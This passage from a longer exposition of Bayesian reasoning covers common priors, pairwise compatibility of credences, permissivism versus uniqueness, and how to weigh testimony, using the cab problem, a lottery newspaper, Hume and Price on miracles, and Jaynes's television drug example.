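When two people's supports overlap, this test is stricter than the overlap test, because their ratios must also match. Alice and Bob passed the overlap test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a claim, but they are not pairwise compatible. Neither has ruled out anything, so evidence that only rules things out cannot have caused their disagreement.

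Alice and Bob may still have had the same prior, because the list of outcomes may be too coarse. They could have reached these credences by reading two equally reliable instruments. If each outcome specifies what both instruments indicate as well as whether the claim is true, a reading only rules out outcomes. Two outcomes remain after both readings: either the claim is true and Bob's instrument is wrong, or the claim is false and Alice's is wrong. Alice and Bob each give these two outcomes equal probability, so they are pairwise compatible after all. The test is therefore fair only if the outcomes are detailed enough to express everybody's evidence.

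Pairwise compatibility is also more lenient in one way, because two people pass automatically if they have no ratios to compare, which happens when there is no outcome that both consider possible. If one person is certain that the metal is gold and another is certain that it is iron, both may still have started by giving every metal probability 1/7. At least one of them has ruled out the actual metal, but the fault may lie in the evidence rather than in either prior.

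### Pairs that agree in a group that cannot

In the second example, everyone knows from the start that the metal is not silver. Grace, Tara and Petra have new credences, which do not come from the earlier ones:

| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminium | Bismuth | Iron | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Petra | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

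Each pair now has a single metal in common. Grace and Tara share iron, Tara and Petra share bismuth, and Grace and Petra share platinum. If any two of them pooled their evidence, they would become certain of the metal they share, so the three are pairwise compatible.

Yet the three have no common prior. Grace considers iron more probable than platinum, and ruling out other metals cannot have changed that order, so a common prior would have to put iron above platinum too. By the same reasoning, Petra's credences require platinum to be above bismuth, and Tara's require bismuth to be above iron:

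P(iron) > P(platinum) > P(bismuth) > P(iron).

No probabilities can satisfy all three ratios. Each is 3 to 2, so together they would make iron 27/8 times as probable as itself.

Grace, Tara and Petra have between them ruled out every metal, so at least one of them has ruled out the actual one. Alice, Bob and Charlie had the same problem after Charlie misread the die, but they had all started by giving each number 1/6, so one bad report was enough to explain the conflict. Bad reports cannot fully explain the conflict between Grace, Tara and Petra. If all three conditionalized, they must also have weighed the metals differently before they had any evidence.

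### A fourth person

Suppose that Fred joins this group, with evidence that leaves only platinum, bismuth and iron. To be compatible with Grace, he must give platinum and iron probabilities in the ratio 2 to 3. To be compatible with Tara, he must give iron and bismuth probabilities in the same ratio. Compatibility with both requires him to give platinum 4/19, iron 6/19 and bismuth 9/19. But Petra's probabilities for platinum and bismuth are in the ratio 3 to 2, while Fred's would be in the ratio 4 to 9. Whatever credences he chooses, he will be incompatible with at least one of the three. Because Fred has to compare all three metals, a conflict that did not show up between any two of the others becomes a disagreement between him and at least one of them.

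Suppose instead that Fred joins the first group, which considered silver possible, and gives platinum 2/11, bismuth 3/11 and iron 6/11. He is compatible with each of the others, and his credences come from the same prior as theirs, which gives those metals 2/27, 3/27 and 6/27, for a total of 11/27. But Fred has ruled out silver, the only metal the other three all left open. A group can therefore have a common prior even if no outcome is open to everyone in it.

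### The hole in the pattern of overlaps

Biesel and colleagues' theorem identifies when checking pairs is enough. Each person is represented by a point. A line joins two points if both people give positive probability to the set of outcomes that both consider. A filled triangle joins three points if all three people give positive probability to the set of outcomes they all consider, and a filled solid joins four points by the same rule. Pairwise compatibility guarantees a common prior for every group with a given pattern if and only if the pattern has no hole. A hole is, roughly, a closed loop of lines that the filled triangles do not span. In topological terms, the pattern's first cohomology must vanish.

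The first group makes a filled triangle, because all three people give silver a positive probability. The second group makes only the three sides of a triangle, with a hole in the middle. When Fred joins the second group, he shares a metal with each pair, so three filled triangles meet at his point and cover the hole. When he joins the first group, the result is a tetrahedron with all four faces filled. The faces fill in every loop on its surface, so the pairwise test still works despite the empty space inside.

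Loops matter because of how conditionalization rescales a prior. If people have a common prior, each person's credences are that prior multiplied by a factor of their own. In the first example the factors are 27/16 for Grace, 27/20 for Tara and 27/10 for Petra. Someone who did not know the prior could still find the ratio of two people's factors by looking at an outcome they share. Grace gives silver 1/4 and Tara gives it 1/5, so Grace's factor is 5/4 of Tara's. Tara's is 1/2 of Petra's, and Petra's is 8/5 of Grace's. Multiplying these round the loop gives

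5/4 × 1/2 × 8/5 = 1.

The factors are consistent only if their product is 1, just as changing pounds into dollars, then euros, then back into pounds should return the original sum if there are no fees. When three people compare their credences in one shared outcome, the product is always 1, because each person's credence appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. The product is therefore also 1 around any loop spanned by filled triangles. It need not be 1 for the second group, because each pair has to compare credences in a different metal. Each ratio in that group is 3/2, so the product is 27/8.

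A hole makes this failure possible but not inevitable. Alice, Bob and Charlie also form an empty triangle, since any two of them leave open two numbers that the third has ruled out. But each of them gave all their remaining numbers the same probability, so their ratios are all 1 and they have a common prior.

If everyone in a group gives positive probability to the actual outcome, they all share that outcome, so every triangle is filled and there is no hole. Biesel had proved this special case earlier. A conflict that no pair can detect therefore arises only when someone has given probability zero to the actual outcome.

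The theorem requires an overlap to have positive probability. If Grace, Tara and Petra in the second example all add silver back to their lists of possible metals but give it probability zero, the three lists share a metal. But zero divided by zero is undefined, so silver can't be used to find anyone's factor. The triangle stays empty, and the cycle of inequalities remains.

It is a bigger problem if two people's evidence leaves an outcome open but only one of them gives it probability zero, and the theorem needs an extra assumption to exclude this case. Suppose that Grace's evidence leaves platinum and iron, and she gives each 1/2. Walter's evidence leaves iron and copper, but he gives iron zero because of a feeling. The definition compares two people only on outcomes to which both give positive probability, so Grace and Walter count as pairwise compatible, and two unconnected points have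 no hole. But they have no common prior, since it would have to give iron a positive probability to match Grace's credences and zero to match Walter's. The theorem holds if everybody gives positive probability to each outcome that their evidence leaves open, as the people in all four metal examples do.

### Harsanyi's doctrine

People who share a prior can disagree solely because their evidence differs. Whether rational people must share a prior is a separate question, which economists encountered in the theory of games whose players are unsure about one another. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, called a game *consistent* if all the players' probabilities follow by conditionalization from one basic distribution, and *inconsistent* otherwise. Economists call the view that differences in probability should reflect only differences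 in information the "Harsanyi doctrine". Harsanyi himself was more cautious. He recommended consistent models "in the absence of special reasons to the contrary", but he also extended his theory to inconsistent games.

The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the doctrine by arguing that rational people with the same information have the same beliefs. The doctrine also draws support from the difference between probabilities and tastes. People ask experts how likely a dam is to fail, and they criticize wishful thinking, but they don't need an expert to tell them whether they like coffee. This is a good reason to think that some priors are worse than others, but it does not show that only one is rational. Hédoin (2016) argues in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Aumann's defence is purely formal.

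Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, describes a theorem that connects betting to what people would believe on each piece of evidence they might receive. They have a common prior if and only if no bet between them is one that everyone expects to gain from, whatever evidence they receive. Suppose Tom offers to sell Ruth the £52 promise on the ace of hearts for £1.50. Both expect to gain if she sees that the card is red, but she will refuse if she sees that it is black. If they had started from different priors, they might both have expected to gain whichever colour she saw. That would be odd, but it would not make either of them incoherent, for the same reason that the bookmaker's profit did not.

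Hellman also reports the economist Faruk Gul's objections that observers often know only people's posteriors, and that there may never have been a time when those people had no information. Moreover, most possible collections of posteriors have no common prior, which counts against assuming that real people have one. This is weaker evidence about what rationality requires, because most possible collections may also be unreasonable.

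*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) replaces the common prior with a condition that seems more basic, that two people with the same information give the same probabilities. In the second metal example, any two of Grace, Tara and Petra would agree if they pooled what they know. But on Fred's evidence, which leaves platinum, bismuth and iron, their priors could not all give the same probabilities. The condition therefore rules out their credences only if it applies to evidence that none of the three has.

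### One rational prior or several

According to a closely related claim in philosophy, the *uniqueness thesis*, a body of evidence permits only one rational credence in any claim. *Permissivists* deny this. Suppose that two people know only that the metal is grey. One has Grace's credences from the first example, and so gives iron 3/8. The other gives platinum, aluminium, silver and iron 1/4 each. If the uniqueness thesis is true, at most one of them is fully rational.

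Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, states a Bayesian version of the thesis, in which a person is fully rational only if their credences come from conditionalizing a single prior, the same for everyone, on their total evidence. Lederman considers only finitely many outcomes and assumes that the prior gives each a positive probability. On this view, any two rational people are compatible, provided the outcomes are detailed enough to express their evidence.

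One objection to the uniqueness thesis, on which there is one rational prior, uses Aumann's theorem that, roughly, people with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree. Scientists who have argued for decades know one another's opinions and still disagree, as do jurors after a long trial. They do not seem irrational, so according to the objection they cannot all have the same prior. Lederman replies that the theorem needs further assumptions, for example that people know which prior they share and know that they all know it. The uniqueness thesis does not imply that anybody can identify the rational prior. This reply seems good, but it gives no positive reason to believe the thesis.

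The best positive reason is that a choice between equally rational priors looks arbitrary. The philosopher Roger White imagines a student who already has all the evidence about some claim. She knows that one university would train her to believe it and another would train her to reject it. White asks why she shouldn't toss a coin instead of studying for years, if both ways of reasoning are rational. Richard Feldman similarly argues that when people discover in discussion that they have different starting points, each needs a reason to prefer their own.

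Titelbaum and Kopec (2019), in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, reply for the permissivists that, outside deductive cases, evidence supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning, which Bayesians can represent as a prior. On this view, grey colour may raise the probability of iron by different amounts for two people, and there is no further fact about how much it really supports iron. A permissivist can then deny that anyone needs a reason for preferring their own method to other rational ones. But once a person has a prior, conditionalization allows only one response to each piece of evidence.

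Titelbaum supports this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Call a thing grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. If there is one correct measure of support, it must favour some descriptions over others. People cannot learn from evidence which ones it favours, because they would already have to know that to interpret the evidence. So either they cannot tell what their evidence supports, or they know without any evidence which descriptions to prefer. Titelbaum finds both options too extreme.

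This is a real difficulty for uniqueness, but many people would readily say that they know in advance to prefer "green". A permissivist who refuses to say so has trouble criticizing someone who expects the next emerald to be blue. Kopec's more moderate reason for permissivism is that people may have different goals in forming beliefs and may therefore need different methods.

Defenders of uniqueness also worry that permissivism makes agreement in science hard to explain. Titelbaum and Kopec distinguish between scientists who agree after consulting one another and those who agree while working in isolation. They think permissivists can explain the first kind of agreement. Insisting that isolated scientists ought to reach the same conclusion only restates uniqueness, so it cannot serve as an argument for uniqueness.

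### When sharing the evidence is not enough

Suppose the two people who know only that the metal is grey have shared all their evidence, including what they know about how common each metal is, and still disagree about how likely it is to be iron. If both have conditionalized, they must have different priors. Supporters of uniqueness conclude that at least one of the two is less than fully rational, though the disagreement does not show which. Permissivists think both may be rational.

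They may still have reason to take each other's opinions into account. Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, considers two people who share all their evidence and know that they are both rational. If one of them plans to keep her credence whatever the other's is, she must think that his opinion adds no information to hers. But he has considered the same evidence just as rationally, so she has no grounds for thinking this.

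Levinstein illustrates this with 500 claims that both people treat as independent. One person gives each claim a probability of 0.6, and the other gives each 0.4. The first is then about 99.9996 per cent sure that more than half are true, while the second gives this a probability of about 0.0002 per cent. The first could bet her savings that most of the claims are true while admitting that betting the other way would have been just as rational.

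These extreme numbers depend on treating the claims as independent. Someone who suspected that her prior made her overconfident in general would expect to be wrong about many of the claims together, so she would be much less sure about the total. But that suspicion would also give her a reason to listen to the other person, as Levinstein recommends.

He also considers an argument that would turn permissivism back into uniqueness. Suppose somebody knows that her credences are not rational and would adopt any prior that she learned was rational. She learns that prior A is rational, and then that prior B is too. She ends up with A's credences conditional on both facts. If she had learned the facts in the opposite order, she would have ended up with B's credences conditional on both. The order should make no difference, so A and B must agree conditional on both being rational.

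Levinstein responds that a person's attraction to a prior can itself be evidence for it. Some weather forecasters judge the same data better than others do, though they cannot explain why. A forecaster with a good record may therefore be justified in trusting her own judgement. This argument helps less when two people know nothing about where their priors came from. Levinstein also leaves open whether two rational people can still disagree once they share this kind of evidence too.

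More evidence may also end the disagreement. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two people's priors are not dogmatic and both observe the same complete and endless sequence of evidence, their probabilities for future events will converge. Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher John Earman's complaint that such results are irrelevant to explaining why scientists agree about the evidence they have now. The complaint is fair, but the theorem still gives two people who disagree about iron a reason to keep testing it, unless one of them gave iron probability zero from the start.

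## A newspaper report of a winning lottery ticket

In the first metal example, Grace, Tara and Petra became certain of silver by sharing their evidence. This works only if they believe one another. Tara has not tested whether the metal is precious, but has heard Petra say so. What Tara should conclude depends on how likely Petra was to say it if it was true, and how likely if it was false.

### A speaker who reports only truths

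Tom and Ruth stopped disagreeing about the card once she told him that it was red and he believed her. If he is certain that she reports only truths, hearing E from her amounts to learning E. They had the same prior, and E was the only thing she knew that he didn't, so their probabilities now match.

Truthfulness alone does not guarantee this. Tom learns that the card is red, but he also learns that somebody chose to tell him so, and that choice may carry information. Ruth saw only the colour, so what she said could not depend on the suit. But suppose a dealer has seen the whole card, and Tom knows that the dealer announces every heart as "a heart" and every diamond as "a red card". If Tom hears "a red card", he should give the ace of hearts probability zero, although the dealer has said nothing false. A listener who hears E learns only E when the speaker never says it falsely and is equally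 likely to say it in every outcome where E is true.

### A witness who says the cab was green

Most speakers are sometimes wrong. The hearer then needs the likelihood ratio of the report:

P(the speaker says E | E) / P(the speaker says E | not-E).

Suppose a cab hits a pedestrian at night and drives away. In this city 15 per cent of cabs are green and the rest are blue, and both kinds are equally prone to accidents. A witness says the cab was green. Tests in similar light show that she identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made a puzzle of this kind famous, because many people answer that there is an 80 per cent chance the cab was green.

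The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The prior odds on green are 15 to 85, or 3 to 17, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of 12/29, or about 41 per cent. In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve green cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them green. The other 85 would involve blue cabs, and she would call 17 of those green. She would say "green" 29 times and be right 12 times.

She calls 80 per cent of green cabs green, but only 41 per cent of the cabs she calls green really are. The two percentages are easy to confuse because they are equal if the test uses equal numbers of green and blue cabs. They differ on the street, where the numbers are unequal. Her reports of "blue" are right 68 times in 71, or about 96 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of all her reports are still right.

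Her testimony still raises the probability of a green cab from 15 to 41 per cent. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, makes the general point that a report can lower a witness's credibility and still substantially confirm what the witness reports.

### Ten million tickets

Tom holds one of ten million tickets in a fair lottery. The local newspaper prints the right winning number 98 per cent of the time. When it makes a mistake, it prints one of the other numbers at random. This week it prints Tom's number.

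When the paper reports his number as the winner, Tom should be 98 per cent sure that he has won, even though a misprint, at 2 per cent, was far more likely beforehand than a win, at one in ten million. If his ticket won, the chance that the paper would print his number is 0.98. If another ticket won, the paper would have to make a mistake and print his number out of the 9,999,999 wrong ones, and the chance of that is 0.02/9,999,999, or about 2 in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 490 million. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999,999 by this ratio gives odds of exactly 49 to 1, or 98 per cent.

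Over 500 million such draws, Tom's ticket would win about 50 times, and the paper would report 49 of those wins correctly. It would also make about ten million mistakes when other tickets win, but these are spread over ten million numbers, so only about one names Tom's ticket. The paper would therefore report about 50 wins for Tom's ticket, and 49 of those reports would be true.

Suppose now that a joker at the printer's causes all the mistakes, and that whenever another ticket wins, every mistake names Tom's. The prior and the error rate stay the same. If Tom has lost, the chance of a report that he has won is now 0.02 instead of 2 in a billion. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.02, or 49, and the posterior odds are 49 to 9,999,999, which is a probability of about 5 in a million. In the 500 million draws there are still 49 true reports that Tom has won, but now about ten million false ones.

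### Improbable because specific

The prior is the same in both lotteries, so it cannot explain the difference. McGrew argues that a low prior does not lower a witness's credibility if the outcome is improbable only because it is specific. Some ticket had to win, and each had the same tiny chance. Every number had one chance in ten million of being printed, whether the paper is right or wrong this week, so finding Tom's number there is no sign of a mistake. If the improbability of the number were a reason for doubt, readers would have to disbelieve the paper every week, even though it is right 98 weeks in 100.

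With the joker at work, seeing Tom's number in the paper is evidence of a mistake, because a correct report has one chance in ten million of naming his ticket and a mistaken one is almost certain to name it. Any other number in the paper is almost certainly right. A reader who had never heard of the joker would still believe a report that named Tom's ticket.

A model in Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, covers both lotteries. A source is either reliable, with probability ρ, or answers without regard to the truth, in which case it gives a positive report with some fixed probability r. The likelihood ratio of a positive report is

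[ρ + (1 − ρ)r] / [(1 − ρ)r].

With ρ at 0.98, the ratio is 50 if an unreliable source always names Tom's ticket, and about 490 million if it picks from all ten million tickets at random. Two equally reliable sources can therefore provide evidence of very different strength.

Even when a newspaper's mistakes are random, not every improbable report is credible. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, describes a draw with four possible results, A, B, C and D, each a hundred times less likely than the one before. A newspaper reports the result correctly 97 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. A report of A is then true 99.99 per cent of the time, a report of B about 49 per cent, a report of C about 1 per cent and a report of D less than 0.01 per cent. D is much rarer than the other results, not just specific, yet a mistaken report is as likely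 to name D as B or C.

### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

The most famous dispute about improbable reports began with David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748). Hume held that people trust witnesses because, in their experience, witnesses are usually right. But experience also supports the laws of nature, and without exception, so anyone who hears a report of a miracle must weigh one body of experience against the other. Hume concluded that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event.

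The maxim works for questions with two possible answers. Let h be the prior probability of the event, and suppose a witness has the same chance f of being wrong whether or not it happened. The probability that the event happens and the witness reports it is h(1 − f), and the probability of a false report of it is (1 − h)f. The first is larger exactly when h is larger than f, so after the report the event is more likely than not only if the witness was less likely to be wrong than the event was to happen.

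Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013) illustrates this with a medical test. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and the test is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Millican credits Hume with anticipating what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging a report of it.

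Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who had published Bayes's essay, replied to Hume in 1767. He pointed out that the odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet people rightly believe an ordinary report of it. Hume's maxim gives the wrong answer for Tom's newspaper, because a 2 per cent chance of a mistake is much greater than a one in ten million chance of winning.

Price also saw why the joker matters. Suppose people have bet that a certain number will be drawn first. If somebody who knows about the bet tells them that it was, they will hesitate to believe him. But they will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet, because he has no reason to name that number except that he heard it drawn.

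But Price went too far in the other direction. He held that if a witness does not mean to deceive and is wrong one time in ten, anything the witness reports has a probability of nine in ten, however improbable it was before. In one of his examples, somebody draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, and a witness reports that it was black. If the witness mistakes either colour for the other one time in ten, the probability that the ball was black is only 1/12, because the witness could mistake any of the 99 white balls for black, and each mistake would produce the same report. That makes the case similar to the cab case, and Price was wrong to treat it like the lottery.

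Millican repairs the maxim by asking how probable this particular false report is. Testimony makes an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event, supposing it did not happen, is less probable than the event itself. If the newspaper errs at random, the chance of a false report that Tom has won is 2 in a billion, well below the one in ten million chance that he did win, so he is justified in believing the report. If the joker is at work, the chance of a false report is 2 in 100, and he is not justified in believing it. As Millican says, the revised maxim cannot be used to dismiss all reports of miracles together. We have to find out how often people falsely report that kind of event.

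### Enough witnesses for any prior above zero

McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, notes that Rodney Holder and John Earman have used Bayesian methods to show that testimony can in principle overcome any prior probability above zero, however low. Charles Babbage had argued much the same against Hume in 1838.

Suppose that several witnesses are conditionally independent, like Alice's and Bob's lamps. Each reports the event with probability p if it happened and with probability q if it did not. If n witnesses all report it, each multiplies the odds by p/q, so that

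posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)ⁿ.

As long as p is greater than q, the last factor grows without limit. Ten witnesses as reliable as the one who saw the cab multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. That raises a probability of one in a million to slightly more than one half, as twenty heads in a row did for the two-headed coin.

Earman stresses that the individual witnesses need not be very reliable. Suppose each would report the event 90 per cent of the time if it happened and 60 per cent of the time if it did not. When the event does not happen, these witnesses are wrong more often than right, but each report still multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 35 reports raise a prior probability of one in a million to more than one half. If witnesses are equally likely to report the event whether or not it happened, no number of reports makes any difference. If they are less likely to report it when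 it happened, each report counts against the event.

Further witnesses who agree with the first can also restore the credibility she lost, as McGrew's 2025 paper describes. The credibility of the woman who said that the cab was green fell from 80 per cent to 41. If a second, independent and equally reliable witness agrees with her, the probability that both are right is 48/65, or 74 per cent. If a third such witness agrees, the probability that all three are right is 92 per cent.

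None of this helps if the prior is zero. Haenni and Hartmann give the posterior for a claim with prior h when n of these witnesses affirm it and m deny it:

h / [h + (1 − h) × (q/p)ⁿ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵐ].

If h is 0 and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1, the posterior is also 0, no matter how many witnesses affirm the claim.

Hume discusses an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, but that very strong testimony ought to have convinced him. If a lifetime of seeing only liquid water had reduced the prince's credence in ice to zero, no testimony could have convinced him. Earman thinks Hume's account of induction leads to this zero credence, because it seems to make a law of nature certain once people have observed enough instances without an exception.

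Uniform experience need not make an exception too improbable to believe on testimony. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) cites a standard result that, with reasonable priors, the probability of an exception after n common events in a row is 1/(n + 2). After a million common events, that is about one in a million, and the testimony of ten good witnesses could outweigh those odds.

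Palonen also points out that people know about most past events only from testimony. A long run of agreeing reports is evidence that exceptions are rare, but also that witnesses seldom make mistakes. In Palonen's model these two effects nearly balance, and a single report of an exception raises its probability to about one half. The model assumes that witnesses are as likely to be wrong about a rare event as about a common one. Millican's reply to Earman suggests a reason to doubt this assumption, since someone looking across a misty loch is not equally likely to mistake a log for a monster and a monster for a log.

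### What Hume's defenders reply

Millican denies that Hume gave miracles probability zero. In a letter of 1761 Hume calls the proof against a miracle "full and certain when taken alone", but he adds that such proofs come in degrees and that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one. Millican complains that Earman left out this addition when quoting the letter. The complaint seems fair, and the addition makes Hume's position more reasonable. But Hume's defenders must then accept that good enough testimony could establish a miracle, and argue that nobody has ever had such testimony.

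*Of Miracles* is stronger on this second point than Earman's criticism suggests. Hume says that people enjoy wonders and like to pass them on, and that believers may deceive others for a cause they think is holy. These are reasons to think that q, the chance of a report when nothing happened, is much higher for miracles than for lottery numbers. Hume also distinguished between strange events. He would have accepted eight days of darkness over the whole earth if travellers from every country agreed about it.

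*Miracles and Evidential Probability* (2005) defends Hume by stressing his distinction between marvels, which are only unusual, and miracles, which violate a law of nature. On this reading, people never have enough evidence to justify believing that a law has been violated. A low prior alone does not imply this unless the prior is zero. Millican agrees that a violation of a law is more than an improbable event, but observes that a believer in God may not give divine intervention a very low prior. Two people who disagree about this have different priors, and counting ordinary events will not settle which prior is better.

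The philosopher Robert Fogelin defends Hume with the example of Henry, who keeps telling his friends about chance meetings with celebrities. One story is believable, but after a dozen his friends conclude that he makes them up. Fogelin infers that when a story is improbable enough, we should trust the witness less instead of believing the story.

McGrew supposes that each meeting has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and so does the possibility that Henry is a habitual liar. Henry tells a story 80 per cent of the time if the meeting happened or if he is a liar, and never otherwise. His first story raises both the probability of that meeting and the probability that he is a liar to just over one half. Both can rise because the story rules out what had been the most likely possibility, that he is honest and met nobody. After a second story, the probability that he is a liar is about 99 per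 cent, and the probability of each meeting is only about 2 per cent.

Henry's friends stop believing him because one hypothesis, that he is a liar, explains all his stories, while each meeting would explain only one. McGrew concludes that the example does not carry over to a single report of a single event, however improbable. That is right, but a Humean can reply that there are many reports of miracles. Millican points to the huge number of reports in many religions, and says that no report has clearly survived close examination where that was possible. McGrew rejects judging one report by the failure of others that only vaguely resemble it. So they disagree about how similar reports must be for the failure of some to count against another.

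### Witnesses who share their mistakes

The formula for many witnesses depends heavily on their independence. Suppose that a second witness also says that the cab was green, but that half the time she repeats the first. If the cab was green, the chance that she agrees is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If it was blue, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, and it raises the probability of a green cab to 51 per cent instead of 74. If she always repeats the first witness, her report adds nothing.

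The loss can be much larger. Suppose two newspapers both print Tom's number, and each makes random mistakes 2 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they could both be wrong only by printing the same wrong number by chance, and the odds that Tom has won are about 24 billion to 1. If both copied the number from one agency, and all the mistakes are the agency's, the odds are still only 49 to 1.

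A shared cause of error also limits how strong the evidence from any number of witnesses can be. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the street lighting makes a blue cab look green to everybody. Then if the cab was blue, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that all the witnesses would say it was green, however many there are, so their joint likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100. Under the same limit, no number of witnesses could raise the probability of an event from one in a million to more than about one in 10,000.

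This gives Hume a good answer in another example. He imagines that Queen Elizabeth's doctors and the whole court say that she died, and that she returned a month later to rule for three more years. He would not believe that she had died. Dishonesty and foolishness are so common that he would sooner believe they had combined to produce the story. If a plot or a shared delusion is more probable than a resurrection, testimony from more courtiers will not make the resurrection believable.

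Earman accepts something similar about people who say aliens have abducted them. He would not believe them even if there were hundreds of millions of them, because they have seen the same television programmes and may not be reliable witnesses on this subject. But he does not give alien visits probability zero, and says pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. He also insists that nothing in principle prevents witnesses to a miracle from being independent and reliable enough. Millican thinks a convincing case would need several witnesses whom we know to be independent, each with a record of reliability. He thinks this is especially hard to show when the witnesses belong to the same religion.

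### Sources that a hearer thinks cannot be wrong

A person can also give probability zero to a mistake by a source. Suppose Tom is certain the newspaper never prints a wrong number. He reads that he has won, and his credence goes to 1. The lottery office then tells him that another ticket won. If he thinks the office is wrong one time in a thousand, he must conclude that this is one of those times, and he must also reject every later denial from any source he thinks could be wrong. If the newspaper did make a mistake, he has given probability zero to the actual outcome.

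Tom is worse off if he thinks that the office cannot be wrong either. Before reading anything, he gave probability zero to the newspaper naming his ticket while the office denies that it won, because one of them would have to be mistaken. When both happen, conditionalization requires him to divide by zero. In Haenni and Hartmann's formula, an infallible source has a p of 1 and a q of 0, and the formula is undefined when one such source reports that the ticket won and another reports that it did not. Tom cannot work out which source to believe, or even return to his prior.

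A very small chance of error on each side is enough to avoid this. Suppose Tom began with even odds on some claim. A source that is wrong once in a million times affirms it, and another that is wrong once in a thousand times denies it. The first report multiplies the odds by 999,999 and the second divides them by 999, so the odds that the claim is true are now 1,001 to 1. If the two sources were equally reliable, their reports would cancel and he would be back at even odds.

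Tom's probability of zero is like Walter's in the card game. He should consider both which ticket wins and which ticket the newspaper reports, but he has ruled out, without any evidence, every outcome in which the two differ.

Sometimes a person does have grounds for ruling out a mistake. Haenni and Hartmann discuss the Miller–Rabin test, which computers use to check whether a large number is prime. Mathematicians can prove that the test never rejects a prime number, so a rejection shows that the number is not prime. It passes a number that is not prime at most a quarter of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4, provided each run makes its random choices independently. But the proof covers only the method, so somebody who reads "not prime" on a screen should still leave a little probability for a fault in the program.

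## A television claim heard by people with different expectations

Tom knew how often his newspaper made mistakes, so he could work out how much to believe it. But people who hear the same report may disagree about how much to trust its source. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gives an example in *Probability Theory* (2003). In it, a Mr N claims on television that a commonly used drug is unsafe, and three viewers hear him. *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited*, an essay on when rational people must agree, quotes the example with all its numbers.

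Mr A and Mr C began with a probability of 0.9 that the drug was safe, and Mr B with 0.1. All three are certain that Mr N would make the claim if the drug were unsafe. They disagree about how likely he was to make it if the drug were safe. Mr A puts this chance at 0.01, Mr B at 0.3 and Mr C at 0.99.

For Mr A, the claim is 100 times more probable if the drug is unsafe than if it is safe. His prior odds that it was unsafe were 1 to 9, so his posterior odds are 100 to 9, which leaves a probability of 9/109 that it is safe. The same calculation for the others gives:

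| | Prior that the drug is safe | Chance that Mr N calls a safe drug unsafe | Likelihood ratio for "unsafe" | Posterior that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.083 |
| Mr B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.032 |
| Mr C | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.899 |

Mr N's claim narrowed the gap between Mr A and Mr B from 80 percentage points to 5, but left Mr A and Mr C, who had agreed exactly, 82 points apart. Mr A considers Mr N an honest man doing a public service and stops buying the drug, while Mr C considers him a rascal who would say this whatever the facts and keeps taking it.

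### Why nobody has made a mistake

Jaynes stresses that the viewers learned that Mr N said the drug is unsafe, not that it is unsafe. All three conditionalized correctly on that same evidence.

Before the broadcast, Mr A and Mr C agreed about the drug but disagreed about Mr N. Mr A gave a probability of 0.009 to the drug being safe and Mr N calling it unsafe, while Mr C gave this 0.891. Most of the probability Mr A gave to the drug being safe was for the case in which Mr N kept quiet, which the broadcast ruled out. The broadcast reduced their overall disagreement from 0.88 to 0.82, as measured by the largest gap between their probabilities for any claim about the drug and Mr N.

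Their opinions of Mr N may come from different evidence. If Mr A has seen several of Mr N's reports confirmed and Mr C has seen several refuted, they may still have a common prior, and they could end their disagreement by telling each other what they have seen. If they have the same evidence about him, their priors must differ.

All three viewers also give probability zero to Mr N keeping quiet about an unsafe drug. If he had said nothing, even Mr B would have become certain that the drug was safe. No later evidence could then have changed Mr B's mind, even if Mr N had kept quiet only because he was ill that day. Jaynes may have intended 1 only as a round number for the probability that Mr N would speak out about an unsafe drug. If Mr B had used 0.999 instead, silence would have left him with a probability of about 1 per cent that the drug was unsafe, and he could still have learned the truth.

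### Evidence about Mr N

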